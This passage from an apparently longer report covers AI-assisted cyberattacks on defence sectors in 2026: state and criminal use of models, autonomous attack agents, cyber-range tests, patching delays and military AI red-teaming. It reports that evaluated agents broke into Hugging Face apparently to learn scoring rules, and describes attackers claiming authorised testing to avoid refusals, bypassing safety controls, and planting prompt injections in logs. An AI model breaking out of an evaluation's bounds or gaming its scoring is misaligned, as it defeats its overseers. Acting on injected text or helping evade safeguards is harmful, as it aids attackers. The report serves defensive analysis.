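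Google can see some of what such groups ask its model, Gemini, and in February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that they used it largely as a research assistant. The North Korean group UNC2970, whose members pose as recruiters, used Gemini to look up large defence and cybersecurity companies, their technical jobs and what those jobs paid. With that information, the group could write a job offer that an engineer would believe, like the fake offers that Lazarus used to deliver a tampered PDF viewer.

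Another group, which Google had not linked to any country, searched for e-mail addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all the accounts it had looked for, in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. The Chinese group APT31 pretended to be a security researcher and had Gemini plan tests of specific American targets. Google disabled these groups' accounts and other assets. But a company can't easily block this kind of research in advance, because a question about an engineer's salary looks the same whether a spy or a job seeker asks it.

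In February Google had still not seen state groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI. By May it had found a suspected Chinese group running agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents kept a lasting record of each target's attack surface and switched between scanning tools without being told to. According to the tracker's May edition, the North Korean group APT45 also sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked.

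The best evidence that AI agents have reached the defence sector comes from a campaign in August and September 2026. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, presents its findings in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). Zorz reports that Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn for 25 operations against at least 19 organisations. Seven were in the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing supply chain, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society.

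The attackers accessed or took data from 10 of the 19. Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team ran the whole campaign, and has moderate confidence that the purpose was to collect intelligence for China. The operator often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. Individual operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

The results varied widely in importance:

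- From a programme on defence policy, the attackers obtained about 500 user records, some with US military and government e-mail addresses.
- At a semiconductor company, they guessed a working password and created new administrator accounts.
- At an industry standards body, they obtained dozens of working passwords and overwrote a document for a live ballot.
- At a US teachers' union, they reached more than a million member records.

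An attacker can use five hundred user records to find out who works on defence policy and where to send the next phishing message, even though the records are not military secrets. The overwritten ballot paper shows that an agent with access can steal data and also alter it, for example by changing the labels on training pictures.

Ten successes out of 19 is about 53%. If Anthropic's "handful" means five, the 2025 campaign succeeded against about 17% of its targets. The difference doesn't show that agents became three times as effective in a year, because Unit 42 counted any unauthorised access or data loss, even from a badly protected registration page. A teachers' union is also probably an easier target than a government agency.

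Most of the weaknesses were familiar, such as default passwords, exposed cloud services and old flaws that already had fixes. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks and targets, but not the sophistication of the methods. People also still contributed, since one task came with a supplier's remote-access addresses and shared passwords that somebody must have gathered beforehand.

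The attackers used models from two Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek. They told the models that all the work was authorised testing, and neither company's models refused. Anthropic could ban the accounts it caught in 2025, but when an attacker runs a downloaded model on their own computers, there is no account to ban and no company monitoring the requests.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google also saw attackers use Cairn and a similar framework, PentAGI, against an American aerospace organisation, which may or may not do military work. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) describes an operation that used custom malware to steal credentials from government servers, so not all AI-assisted spies rely on standard tools.

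### Criminals and unidentified attackers

Criminals usually care less about who the victim is. Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) describes one attacker who got round a model's safety controls and used the model to coordinate credential and database theft and to plan telephone fraud. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who used AI agents to break into a company's network within hours.

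Google's May tracker describes a more worrying case, in which several criminal groups planned to attack many organisations at once using a zero-day in a popular server management tool. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have stopped the campaign before it began.

Older tools are poor at finding this kind of flaw. A *fuzzer*, for example, feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes, but this program never crashed. Its developer had wrongly written an exception into the login check. A language model can read the code, infer the check's purpose and detect that the exception defeats it. Google adds that models still handle the complicated access rules of large organisations poorly.

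Google is highly confident that a model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The script contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. These are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code.

In November Google reported what its analysts believe was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. According to Otto, the attackers' system, which Google calls exploit_agent, compared widely used software before and after each security fix. It inferred which flaw the fix had removed, wrote an exploit and ran it against organisations that had not yet updated. A person had approved each attack in the 2025 campaign, but this system operated without human involvement.

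The data that Google found pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google described the attackers as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, but did not name a group or a state. Comments are weak evidence, since anyone can copy code or write in another language. Although the intrusions ran without human help, somebody built the system, supplied its access keys and started it.

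A system like this can attack an organisation without first identifying it as important. If the drone's labelling firm runs the same website software as a French school, the system can break into both. The attackers might then discover that they have access to a defence supplier, and could use that access themselves or sell it to someone more interested in drones.

### How agents give themselves away

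An agent that tries several actions a second leaves many entries in the target's logs. Otto reports Google's view that these tools are faster but less stealthy. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise found that attackers' agents used standard tools and left distinct traces.

This helps only if the target keeps logs and somebody reads them. The early NGC2 prototype kept no record of what its users did, so an agent that had taken over one account could have been very active without any of its actions being logged. A state that wants to stay hidden in a network for years can also slow its agents down, or use them only for reconnaissance and have people do the rest.

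Attackers have also been careless with their own systems. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports that the security firm NorForge found more than 20 Cairn control panels that were open to the public internet and probably in malicious use. The panels revealed the attackers' targets and their instructions to the agents. NorForge also found panels that seemed to belong to legitimate red teams, and these exposed the weaknesses of the teams' clients. An army that hires a red team should therefore ask where the team's tools store their results.

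The public cases may give a misleading picture of who uses agents, because researchers learn about attackers who use a monitored commercial model, leave a control panel open or act conspicuously in a victim's network. A careful intelligence service with its own model could avoid all three. The number of public cases is therefore a minimum, and they probably make AI-assisted attackers look clumsier than the best of them are.

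### A test against a hardened network

Tests can show what a model can do before an attacker is caught using it. The UK's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks, called *cyber ranges*, and measures how far models get without human help. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, was a small, weakly defended network. Taking it over required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

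The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and a design that security reviewers had examined. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

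The designers of Zero Energy had not planted a way in, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses, and both did original security research to get through. Their success is more impressive than success on most earlier tests, because a range with a planted route has a known solution.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. With so few runs, its true success rate on this network could still be as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence. Its success rate on other networks is much less certain, because all 12 runs attacked the same one.

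The conditions also favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, and without it some runs might have taken longer or failed. Nobody was defending the network, whereas staff on a real one could have disconnected a machine or cancelled a password during those five hours if they had noticed the attack. However, a small contractor may have nobody watching its network outside working hours, and the test would be fairly realistic in that case.

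The safeguards limit what people can do with the public version. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can reword a refused request, though repeated attempts may draw attention to the account. Attackers could also switch to another company's less restricted model if one later reaches the same level of ability.

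That may not take long. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute measures length by the time a human expert needs for the task. That rate would increase the length almost sixfold in a year, and newer models have exceeded the projection.

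Real products are still harder in some respects. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. Its success rates were 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, up from 14–17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

Under OpenAI's definition, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Irregular's unsolved challenges suggest that GPT-6 Astra may fall short of the first standard. Zero Energy is closer to the second, and the institute considers its result consistent with a Critical rating for both models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest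 cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

OpenAI's agents also attacked a real system in July 2026, when they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn the evaluation's scoring rules. An attacker who got far enough into such a site could replace the model files that developers, including any military developers, download.

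### What a thousand attempts would cost

An attacker doesn't need anything like the success rate in the UK test. Suppose a state runs an agent once against each of 1,000 defence contractors, at $168 an attempt. The total cost is $168,000. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of each successful entry is $168 divided by p:

| Assumed success rate | Expected entries | Cost per entry |
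| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 | $1,680 |
| 1% | 10 | $16,800 |
| 0.1% | 1 | $168,000 |

If 1% of attempts succeed, each entry costs about as much as a cheap car. Even at 0.1%, the price would be trivial for an intelligence service if it got into the right contractor.

Human attackers would cost far more than the agents. The institute estimated that an attempt on its easier network would take a person 20 hours. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, and would cost $2 million at $100 an hour. The agents could make all 1,000 attempts in a few days if the attacker had enough computing power to run them in parallel.

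The $168 figure is only a rough guide. It is a median, so a few long runs could make the average higher. It also covers only successful runs, which leaves out what attackers spend on failed attempts. Nor does it include the people who prepare the campaign and use the access afterwards, who might soon cost more than the agents.

Using AI to target 1,000 contractors helps an attacker most when access to any one of them would be enough. An attacker who needs the one firm that labels a drone's images gains nothing directly from targeting the other 999, but could still use AI agents to look for a way in through that firm's suppliers or staff.

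A campaign of this size also creates 990 failures that somebody might notice. If only one failure in 200 led a contractor to spot and report the attack, there would be about five reports, and the chance of at least one would be more than 99%. A report from one small firm could warn all the others, but only if it reached someone who could connect it with the other reports and pass on the warning before the agents finished.

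### Agents behind an air gap

An air gap keeps an agent on the internet from scanning the network behind it. It also makes AI-driven malware much less useful inside that network, because the model usually runs elsewhere. For example, PROMPTSPY, Android malware described in Google's May tracker, needs a connection to send a description of the screen to a Gemini model and get back instructions on where to tap.

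To work behind an air gap, the malware would have to carry its own model. A small language model takes up several gigabytes and needs a fairly powerful computer, so it would be much easier to notice than the few lines of code in a tampered library. It would also be much less capable than the models that beat Zero Energy. But if the isolated network has its own AI assistant, the attacker could try to use that instead, through planted text or a stolen account.

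Even when a network is isolated, an attacker can use AI agents outside it to find out which contractors write its software, who works for them and which packages they use. The attacker can then use the agents to try to enter the contractors' own networks.

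## Can defence networks patch and respond fast enough?

Several of the AI-assisted intrusions of 2026 used flaws that already had fixes, so the victims could have prevented them by updating their software in time. Armed forces often can't do that, because somebody has to find the flaw, the software's maker has to write a fix, and the user has to install it before anyone is protected. An attacker can write an exploit at any of these stages.

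If an attacker finds a flaw before the software's maker does, it is a zero-day and there is no fix to install. But attackers often work backwards from a released fix, as the exploit_agent system did. Suppose the maker of the command system's map software releases a fix on a Monday, an attacker has a working exploit by Wednesday, and the army installs the fix six weeks after its release. The map server is then open to attack for 40 days.

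*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found that the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. According to the security company Tenable (2026), Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that the median time to install a fix rose from 32 days to 43.

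Defenders are still ahead on the medians, but the dangerous cases don't show up there. In Garrity's half-year of data, attackers exploited 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, when patching could have helped few victims or none. About 200 flaws, equal to roughly 40% of the half-year's total of 495, came under attack within 31 days. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch would have been too late for those.

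The volume of fixes matters as much as the speed of installing them, because the average number waiting equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average delay. If 30 fixes a month apply to the command system and each takes 40 days to install, about 40 known flaws are open at any time. If the number of fixes doubles, about 80 are open at the same delay, and staff have to cut the delay to 20 days to get back to 40.

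### Why military systems get fixes late

Before the army updates the hypothetical drone, engineers have to check that the new software still reads the camera, works with the radio and sends pictures to the detector in the right format. An official may also have to decide whether the changed system is still covered by its authorisation to operate. A phone company can send an update to a few users first and withdraw it if something breaks, but an army may discover the fault during an operation.

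Many systems can't be taken offline for an update. Breaking Defense's *Why patching networks against cyberattacks is 'very scary'* (2026) reports on a conference in August where several officials raised the problem. "We can't afford the downtime," said Roger Greenwell, the chief information officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's network. Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz of US Strategic Command recalled that when the war between Russia and Ukraine began, the first idea was to stop patching. That proved unworkable, and the command eventually set up a team to review every authorised interruption.

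Engineers can avoid some of the downtime by running two servers and updating one at a time, but they can't do this with a vehicle that carries one radio. Old equipment is even harder to patch, because its maker may have stopped issuing fixes or the new version may need more memory than the machine has. The US Army named old systems and mismatched networks as one of two main problems in a cyber defence exercise in April. New weapons can have the same problem. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly, so a weapon's computers may be old by the time it enters service.

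Some units are also out of contact for long periods, or have only a slow link that they need for orders. A two-gigabyte update takes almost four and a half hours over a one-megabit-per-second connection if nothing else is using it.

Even a promptly installed patch may not fix the flaw. The Defense Intelligence Agency found a zero-day vulnerability in a company's product and reported it. The company issued a fix several weeks later, but when the agency scanned again, the flaw was still there, and officials had to go back to the company.

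### Three decades of deferred maintenance

Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton directs DISA and commands the Pentagon's cyber defence. In September 2026, he said that for three decades the military had "postponed and deferred the sustainment and maintenance of our systems" (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*, 2026). Stanton argued that soldiers understand the readiness of a tank or a ship but have never treated the network as a weapon that needs the same care. Operators can no longer put off patches or new versions of operating systems.

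Older official findings fit this account. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report* says the Pentagon's test office found persistent flaws in software patching in fiscal 2017. A year later, GAO reported that testers routinely found mission-critical weaknesses in weapons under development, according to Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018).

The newest findings are mostly about missing information. DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the systems US Cyber Command uses for its own operations would withstand cyberattack, and it repeated advice from its fiscal 2023 and 2024 reports. In June 2026, GAO found that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the depth and breadth of DOT&E's weapons oversight (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). With fewer testers, a shortage of new public findings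 would be poor evidence that weapons have become safer.

Stanton also said that the number of zero-days had risen tenfold. The published account gives no starting date or source for this, and Google's figures suggest otherwise. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Google attributed the rise to attackers who quickly exploit dangerous known flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

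Google and Stanton may be counting different things. Google means flaws that attackers used before the maker knew of them. If Stanton meant all unfixed flaws, including those that friendly researchers have found with AI, a tenfold rise is easier to believe. An army needs better detection to deal with the first kind and faster fixes from makers to deal with the second.

Third, Stanton warned that attackers can use AI to chain together flaws that seem insignificant. One flaw might reveal the names of a server's users, another might allow unlimited guesses at their passwords, and a third might let an ordinary user change a file that the administrator's account runs. A team that fixed only critical flaws could leave all three open.

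The number of ways to chain flaws together grows much faster than the number of flaws. Ten minor flaws can form 90 ordered pairs, and 20 can form 380. Nearly all of these combinations are useless, and human attackers seldom had time to look for the useful ones, but an AI agent can try far more combinations.

### What 100,000 flaws amount to

Each publicly recorded security flaw gets an identifier called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

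According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws. If that share stayed constant, the number exploited would grow as fast as the total, from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. The share was higher than 1.4% in 2025, when VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones.

| Period | Flaws recorded | Flaws exploited | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2025 | 48,150 | 884 | 1.8% |
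| January to June 2026 | About 35,000 | 495 | 1.4% |
| 1 January to 13 November 2026 | 100,222 | 1,363 | 1.4% |

With seven weeks of the year left, the number of flaws exploited had risen by 54%, while the number recorded had more than doubled. The steady 1.4% within 2026 is less reassuring than it sounds, because VulnCheck listed about 82 newly exploited flaws a month in the first half of the year and, if it counted the same way throughout, more than 190 a month after that. In July Garrity called the impact of AI "real but modest", which was a fair reading of the figures then, but later figures weaken it.

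These percentages are rough. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication, so the two columns don't describe the same flaws. More organisations can now issue CVEs, which raises the total even if software is no less secure. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide one count by the other.

Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports a more hopeful forecast that the number of flaws needing urgent action will stay flat. But the same forecasters expected about 66,000 CVEs for the year, and the actual total passed that long ago.

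No army runs all this software. A third of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026 were in programs for managing websites, which matter more to a contractor's public site than to a command system. Another 28 flaws were in AI products such as gateways and agent tools. Attackers exploited one of these to steal credentials, install cryptocurrency miners and try to move to other machines.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses four questions to decide what comes first:

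- Can an attacker reach the system from the internet?
- Is anyone known to be exploiting the flaw?
- Can attackers automate the whole attack?
- How much control would they gain?

In the most serious cases, CISA's directives give a civilian agency three days to fix a flaw and require it to check whether somebody has already broken in. The directives do not bind the Pentagon, but a military network could apply the same standard.

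This partly conflicts with Stanton's warning about minor flaws. A list of exploited flaws includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and a state saving a chain of flaws for a war will keep it off the list by not using it. The list is a good guide to what an army should patch first, but it doesn't show which flaws are safe to leave unpatched.

### More flaws found than fixed

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

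| Stage | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged to be real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

About 12% of the reported flaws, or 629, had a fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 and says that Anthropic added 11,813 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 counts the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed list, while 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report.

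The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. By that measure, the two-month increase was 208, since Garrity recorded 421 in September. Flaws were still being found much faster than they were fixed. At 208 fixes every two months, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the 4,458 remaining reported flaws. But many of the reports were only weeks old, so the pace may pick up, and maintainers will decide that some of them need no fix.

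Anthropic says that human checking is the limit on its reporting of software flaws. Checking matters because the models' assessments vary in accuracy. Garrity found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities.

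Other maintainers receive many seemingly valid reports at once. *Myths in R2Land* (2026), by the radare2 maintainer pancake, describes a single e-mail containing 372 reports, among which pancake spotted no false positives. Radare2, a program-analysis tool, is maintained by one person as a hobby, yet its rules call for a fix within 24 hours. A package like this can easily end up in a military system, as fast-glob did.

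Delay also gives attackers time to find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's list in September and more than 1,600 in November. Some may be flaws that Anthropic's models reported twice. Others were found by separate teams using similar tools, and a hostile team could find them too.

### The case for the defenders

A defender with enough programmers can fix flaws in bulk before anyone exploits them. Pancake notes that a single Firefox version released in April included fixes for 271 flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model, after about two months of work by more than 100 developers. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

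Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws that defenders found with AI. Garrity counted 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3%, and concluded that access to the best models is more likely to help defenders than attackers. The rate for all flaws was almost the same, so the low number doesn't show that early fixes prevented attacks. It does suggest that the AI-found flaws made public so far have not been unusually useful to attackers.

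AI can also write the fixes, but the evidence is discouraging. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws. A fix counted as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and made no unintended changes, and few fixes did both. The models often closed one route and left another open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and both models now have stronger successors, but an army would want proof of improvement before letting a model patch military equipment.

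### Agents that defend the network

AI may be more useful for detecting intruders. A defensive agent could read the logs of thousands of machines, connect an odd login on one with a new program on another, and disconnect both machines within seconds. In the British test, the fastest AI attacker took a little over five hours, so staff who read their logs the next morning would be too late.

The US Army is trying to build such agents. In April it brought 14 senior executives from technology and security companies to the Pentagon for an exercise set in a future Indo-Pacific crisis, in which an enemy's AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond. The Army wants to try out promising tools within 30 to 90 days, according to its *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Army Cyber Command has since set up a task force to develop agents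 for the Pentagon's network, and under Project Griffin the Army has asked companies for help with AI that defends networks. These plans don't yet show how well the agents work.

Stanton supports automation but won't let anyone release an agent on the network unless they can follow what it is doing. An agent that changes the network's settings, Stanton said, could cut off an infantryman using a radio under fire.

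Arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose an agent checks each of 2,000 devices once an hour and wrongly isolates a healthy device in one check out of 100,000. That is an excellent error rate, but at 48,000 checks a day the agent would still wrongly isolate a device about every two days. If one device in ten carries communications that troops can't do without, the agent would cut off one of those about every three weeks.

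Waiting for a person is risky too, because an intruder can also cut communications. Whether an agent should act alone depends on what the action could break. It could isolate an office laptop at once and let a person reverse the decision later, but ask before acting on a radio gateway. Stanton suggested trying changes first on a *digital twin*, a software copy of the network. This would catch many mistakes, provided the copy stayed accurate as units moved and lost contact.

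A defensive agent is also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, because an intruder can put text into the logs the agent reads, for example by attempting to log in with an instruction as the user name. Ordinary software should therefore limit which devices the agent can disconnect.

### Measures that don't wait for a fix

Because some flaws will always be open, defenders also need ways to limit what an attacker can do with one.

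*Segmentation* divides a network into parts and allows only necessary traffic between them. In an undivided network of 1,000 machines, an intruder on one can try to attack the other 999. If engineers split the network into 20 segments of 50, the intruder can reach only 49 other machines directly and has to get past the traffic controls to reach the rest. Segmentation is the best protection for old equipment that nobody can patch. It suits NGC2 less well, because units need many links to share data, and each link could also give an attacker a route.

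Segmented networks still need patching, because the devices that guard the connections between segments have flaws of their own. Garrity found that attackers continue to target firewalls and similar equipment heavily, and that they keep exploiting new flaws in most makers' products. An army with little time for updates should start with these devices.

*Least privilege* means giving each person and program only the access that their work requires. It limits what an intruder can do with a stolen password, which matters because a firewall may let the intruder's login through as legitimate. The early NGC2 prototype had no such limits. The main difficulty is keeping access up to date, because people change jobs and, in an emergency, commanders tend to grant access that nobody later revokes.

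The Pentagon is pursuing both measures through *zero trust*, which checks every request, even those from inside the network. Arrington, a senior Pentagon technology official, told the House Armed Services Committee that all parts of the department had plans to reach a target level by the end of fiscal 2027. But GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that four of the 24 business programmes it examined had no plan to meet the deadline. Weapons are generally harder to change than business programmes.

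*Deception* means planting false servers, files or passwords that no honest user has a reason to touch. Any contact with a decoy is a strong sign of an intruder, though decoys don't block attacks. Suppose 20 of a network's 200 machines are decoys. An intruder who tries ten machines at random has about a 66% chance of touching at least one decoy, and an agent that scans all 200 is certain to. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines on the internet to attract attackers. These machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026.

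A careful attacker may recognise a decoy, for instance because nobody ever logs in to it, and the decoy's alarm only helps if staff respond to it. For a small contractor with no night staff, segmentation and least privilege are probably a better place to start, because they work even when nobody is monitoring the network.

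## How are military AI systems tested and approved against these attacks?

An official who signs an authorisation to operate accepts the system's remaining security risk. Before signing, the official checks for safeguards such as segmentation, limited access and up-to-date software.

The approval process is much the same for a payroll server and a drone. The system's owners judge how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. They then choose security controls from a NIST catalogue, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins. An assessor checks the controls by reading documents, interviewing staff and testing the system. An official receives the results and a list of unfixed weaknesses, then approves the system, rejects it or sets conditions.

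The invented drone and its command system could do well in such a review and still be easy to mislead:

| Control | What an assessor can confirm | What an attacker might still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Only named staff can replace the model file | Poison the pictures before training |
| Signatures | The drone loads only the contractor's signed model | Paint a tank so that the signed model misses it |
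| Flaw scanning | The map software has no known unpatched flaws | Plant a sentence that changes the assistant's summary |
| Logging | The system records every query and answer | Cause a wrong answer that looks normal in the log |

A system could satisfy every entry in the middle column and still fail to report a tank painted to fool it. The controls are necessary anyway, because an attacker who can replace the model file could cause the same failure without painting the tank.

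An official can also ask for a test that attacks the model itself. The Pentagon's 2025 guide to AI cybersecurity risk helps officials adapt the process to AI. But the test requires people who know how to attack a model and a way to decide whether they succeeded.

In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress required an "expedited review process" for products seeking authorisation, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. This could help an army install fixes sooner, but reviewers would still be checking the same controls and would learn nothing more about the model.

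### What counts as a successful attack

A conventional penetration test, in which authorised testers try to break into a system, usually counts as successful when the testers gain something they shouldn't have, such as an administrator's password or a copy of a database. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that this standard is too narrow for AI, and that a test should also count as successful if the testers make the AI behave in a way that defeats the system's purpose.

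For example, a tester could use indirect prompt injection on an assistant that helps a security team sort alerts, making it downgrade a serious alert so that no analyst sees it. A conventional test might record no compromise because the tester stole no password and broke into no server, even though the assistant failed at its job.

The definition covers a mistake only if an attacker has a feasible way to influence the system and the testers have stated in advance what that attacker knows and can do. The testers must also observe the AI's behaviour and show that it violated an objective.

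For the drone, the objective might be to report any tank within one minute. The assumed attacker can paint vehicles but can't see the detector's output. If the drone fails to report a painted tank on six passes out of ten, but an unpainted tank on only one, the testers have good evidence of a successful attack. If fog hides both tanks equally often, the drone has a reliability problem, but nobody has attacked it. Testers therefore need an unpainted tank for comparison, and preferably a third with an ordinary pattern, like the ordinary design in the roof-decal tests.

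Because a model may respond differently each time, Allahbakhsh and colleagues also want test reports to state how often an attack worked and under what conditions. A finding such as "six passes out of ten, in daylight, below 40 metres" is more useful to an official than "vulnerable to camouflage".

The paper proposes a method and illustrates it with an invented example. The method depends on well-chosen objectives. If the stated objective is only to detect vehicles, a drone that labels every tank "lorry" would pass. Officers who will use the system should therefore help write the objectives, along with the contractor that has to meet them.

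### The red team that DARPA is building

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called SABER to work out how to attack military AI under realistic conditions. Its manager, an Army officer named Bastian, described in a presentation to possible contractors how far AI testing lagged behind ordinary cyber testing (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*).

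The Pentagon tests ordinary cybersecurity in six phases. Testers establish the requirements, map the attack surface, search for weaknesses with the developers' cooperation, and then attack the system as an enemy would. They repeat the last two steps under operational conditions. For AI, Bastian found only early ideas about requirements and attack surfaces and isolated searches for weaknesses, with none of the later phases in place.

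Most published attacks come from laboratories. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that laboratory researchers have complete control over the data and can see inside the model, so their results may not carry over to a battlefield. The failure of RAND's patches in the desert supports this. But laboratory tests can also understate the danger if researchers try only one technique at a time. In Bastian's words, "what we haven't fully explored is how an adversary can combine these things".

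SABER's red team combines four kinds of technique:

- physical changes, such as camouflage or decoys
- attacks on the model, such as poisoned data or calculated patterns
- intrusions into computers and networks
- electronic warfare, such as jamming or false signals

Bastian's diagram of a typical system marks eight points of attack. An attacker could change the scenery that will appear in training images, interfere with a sensor, corrupt the link from the sensor to the data store, or poison the stored data. They could also alter the model, degrade the data it receives during use, query it to extract secret information, or show the model a trigger or a patch.

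The techniques count only if they affect the AI. The programme excludes a cyberattack that shuts down a command post but includes one that corrupts a camera's pictures so that the vehicle misjudges its path. This rule keeps the red team from succeeding with attacks that existing cyber tests already cover.

Companies develop the attack techniques, and one company combines them into a toolkit. A government team then carries out the attacks, with help from national laboratories, research centres and military operators. Separate "blue teams" provide the vehicles. Bastian wants an AI agent to eventually recommend the most promising attacks for each new system.

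### A ground vehicle and a drone

The first target is a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain. It can carry ordinary and thermal cameras, laser and radar sensors, and GPS. The red team tries to confuse the software that locates the vehicle, identifies what surrounds it and builds a map. Errors there can spread to the route-planning software and make the vehicle slow down or go the wrong way. The main measure is the vehicle's average speed.

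The second target is a drone with rotors, an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one. Its makers are adding autonomy so that it can finish a reconnaissance or strike mission if jamming cuts off its operator. The attackers could exploit this autonomy by jamming the link, so that no person can correct the drone, and then feeding it false sensor data. The test measures how often the drone completes its mission.

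According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will attack with four levels of knowledge about the model. In a white-box test the team has full details of the model, and in a grey-box test it has some of them. In a black-box test it can usually only send inputs and read the outputs, and in a "hidden-box" test it apparently can't do even that. These levels cover a range of enemies, from one who has recovered a drone to one who has only seen it fly past.

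The team must also handle several sensors at once and will vary how conspicuous its attacks are. It will test poisoned data too, although DARPA doesn't guarantee that a blue team will train on that data.

Each vehicle gets a nine-month series of tests, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. Each experiment lasts at least seven days. Bastian scores the red team with a formula:

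R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

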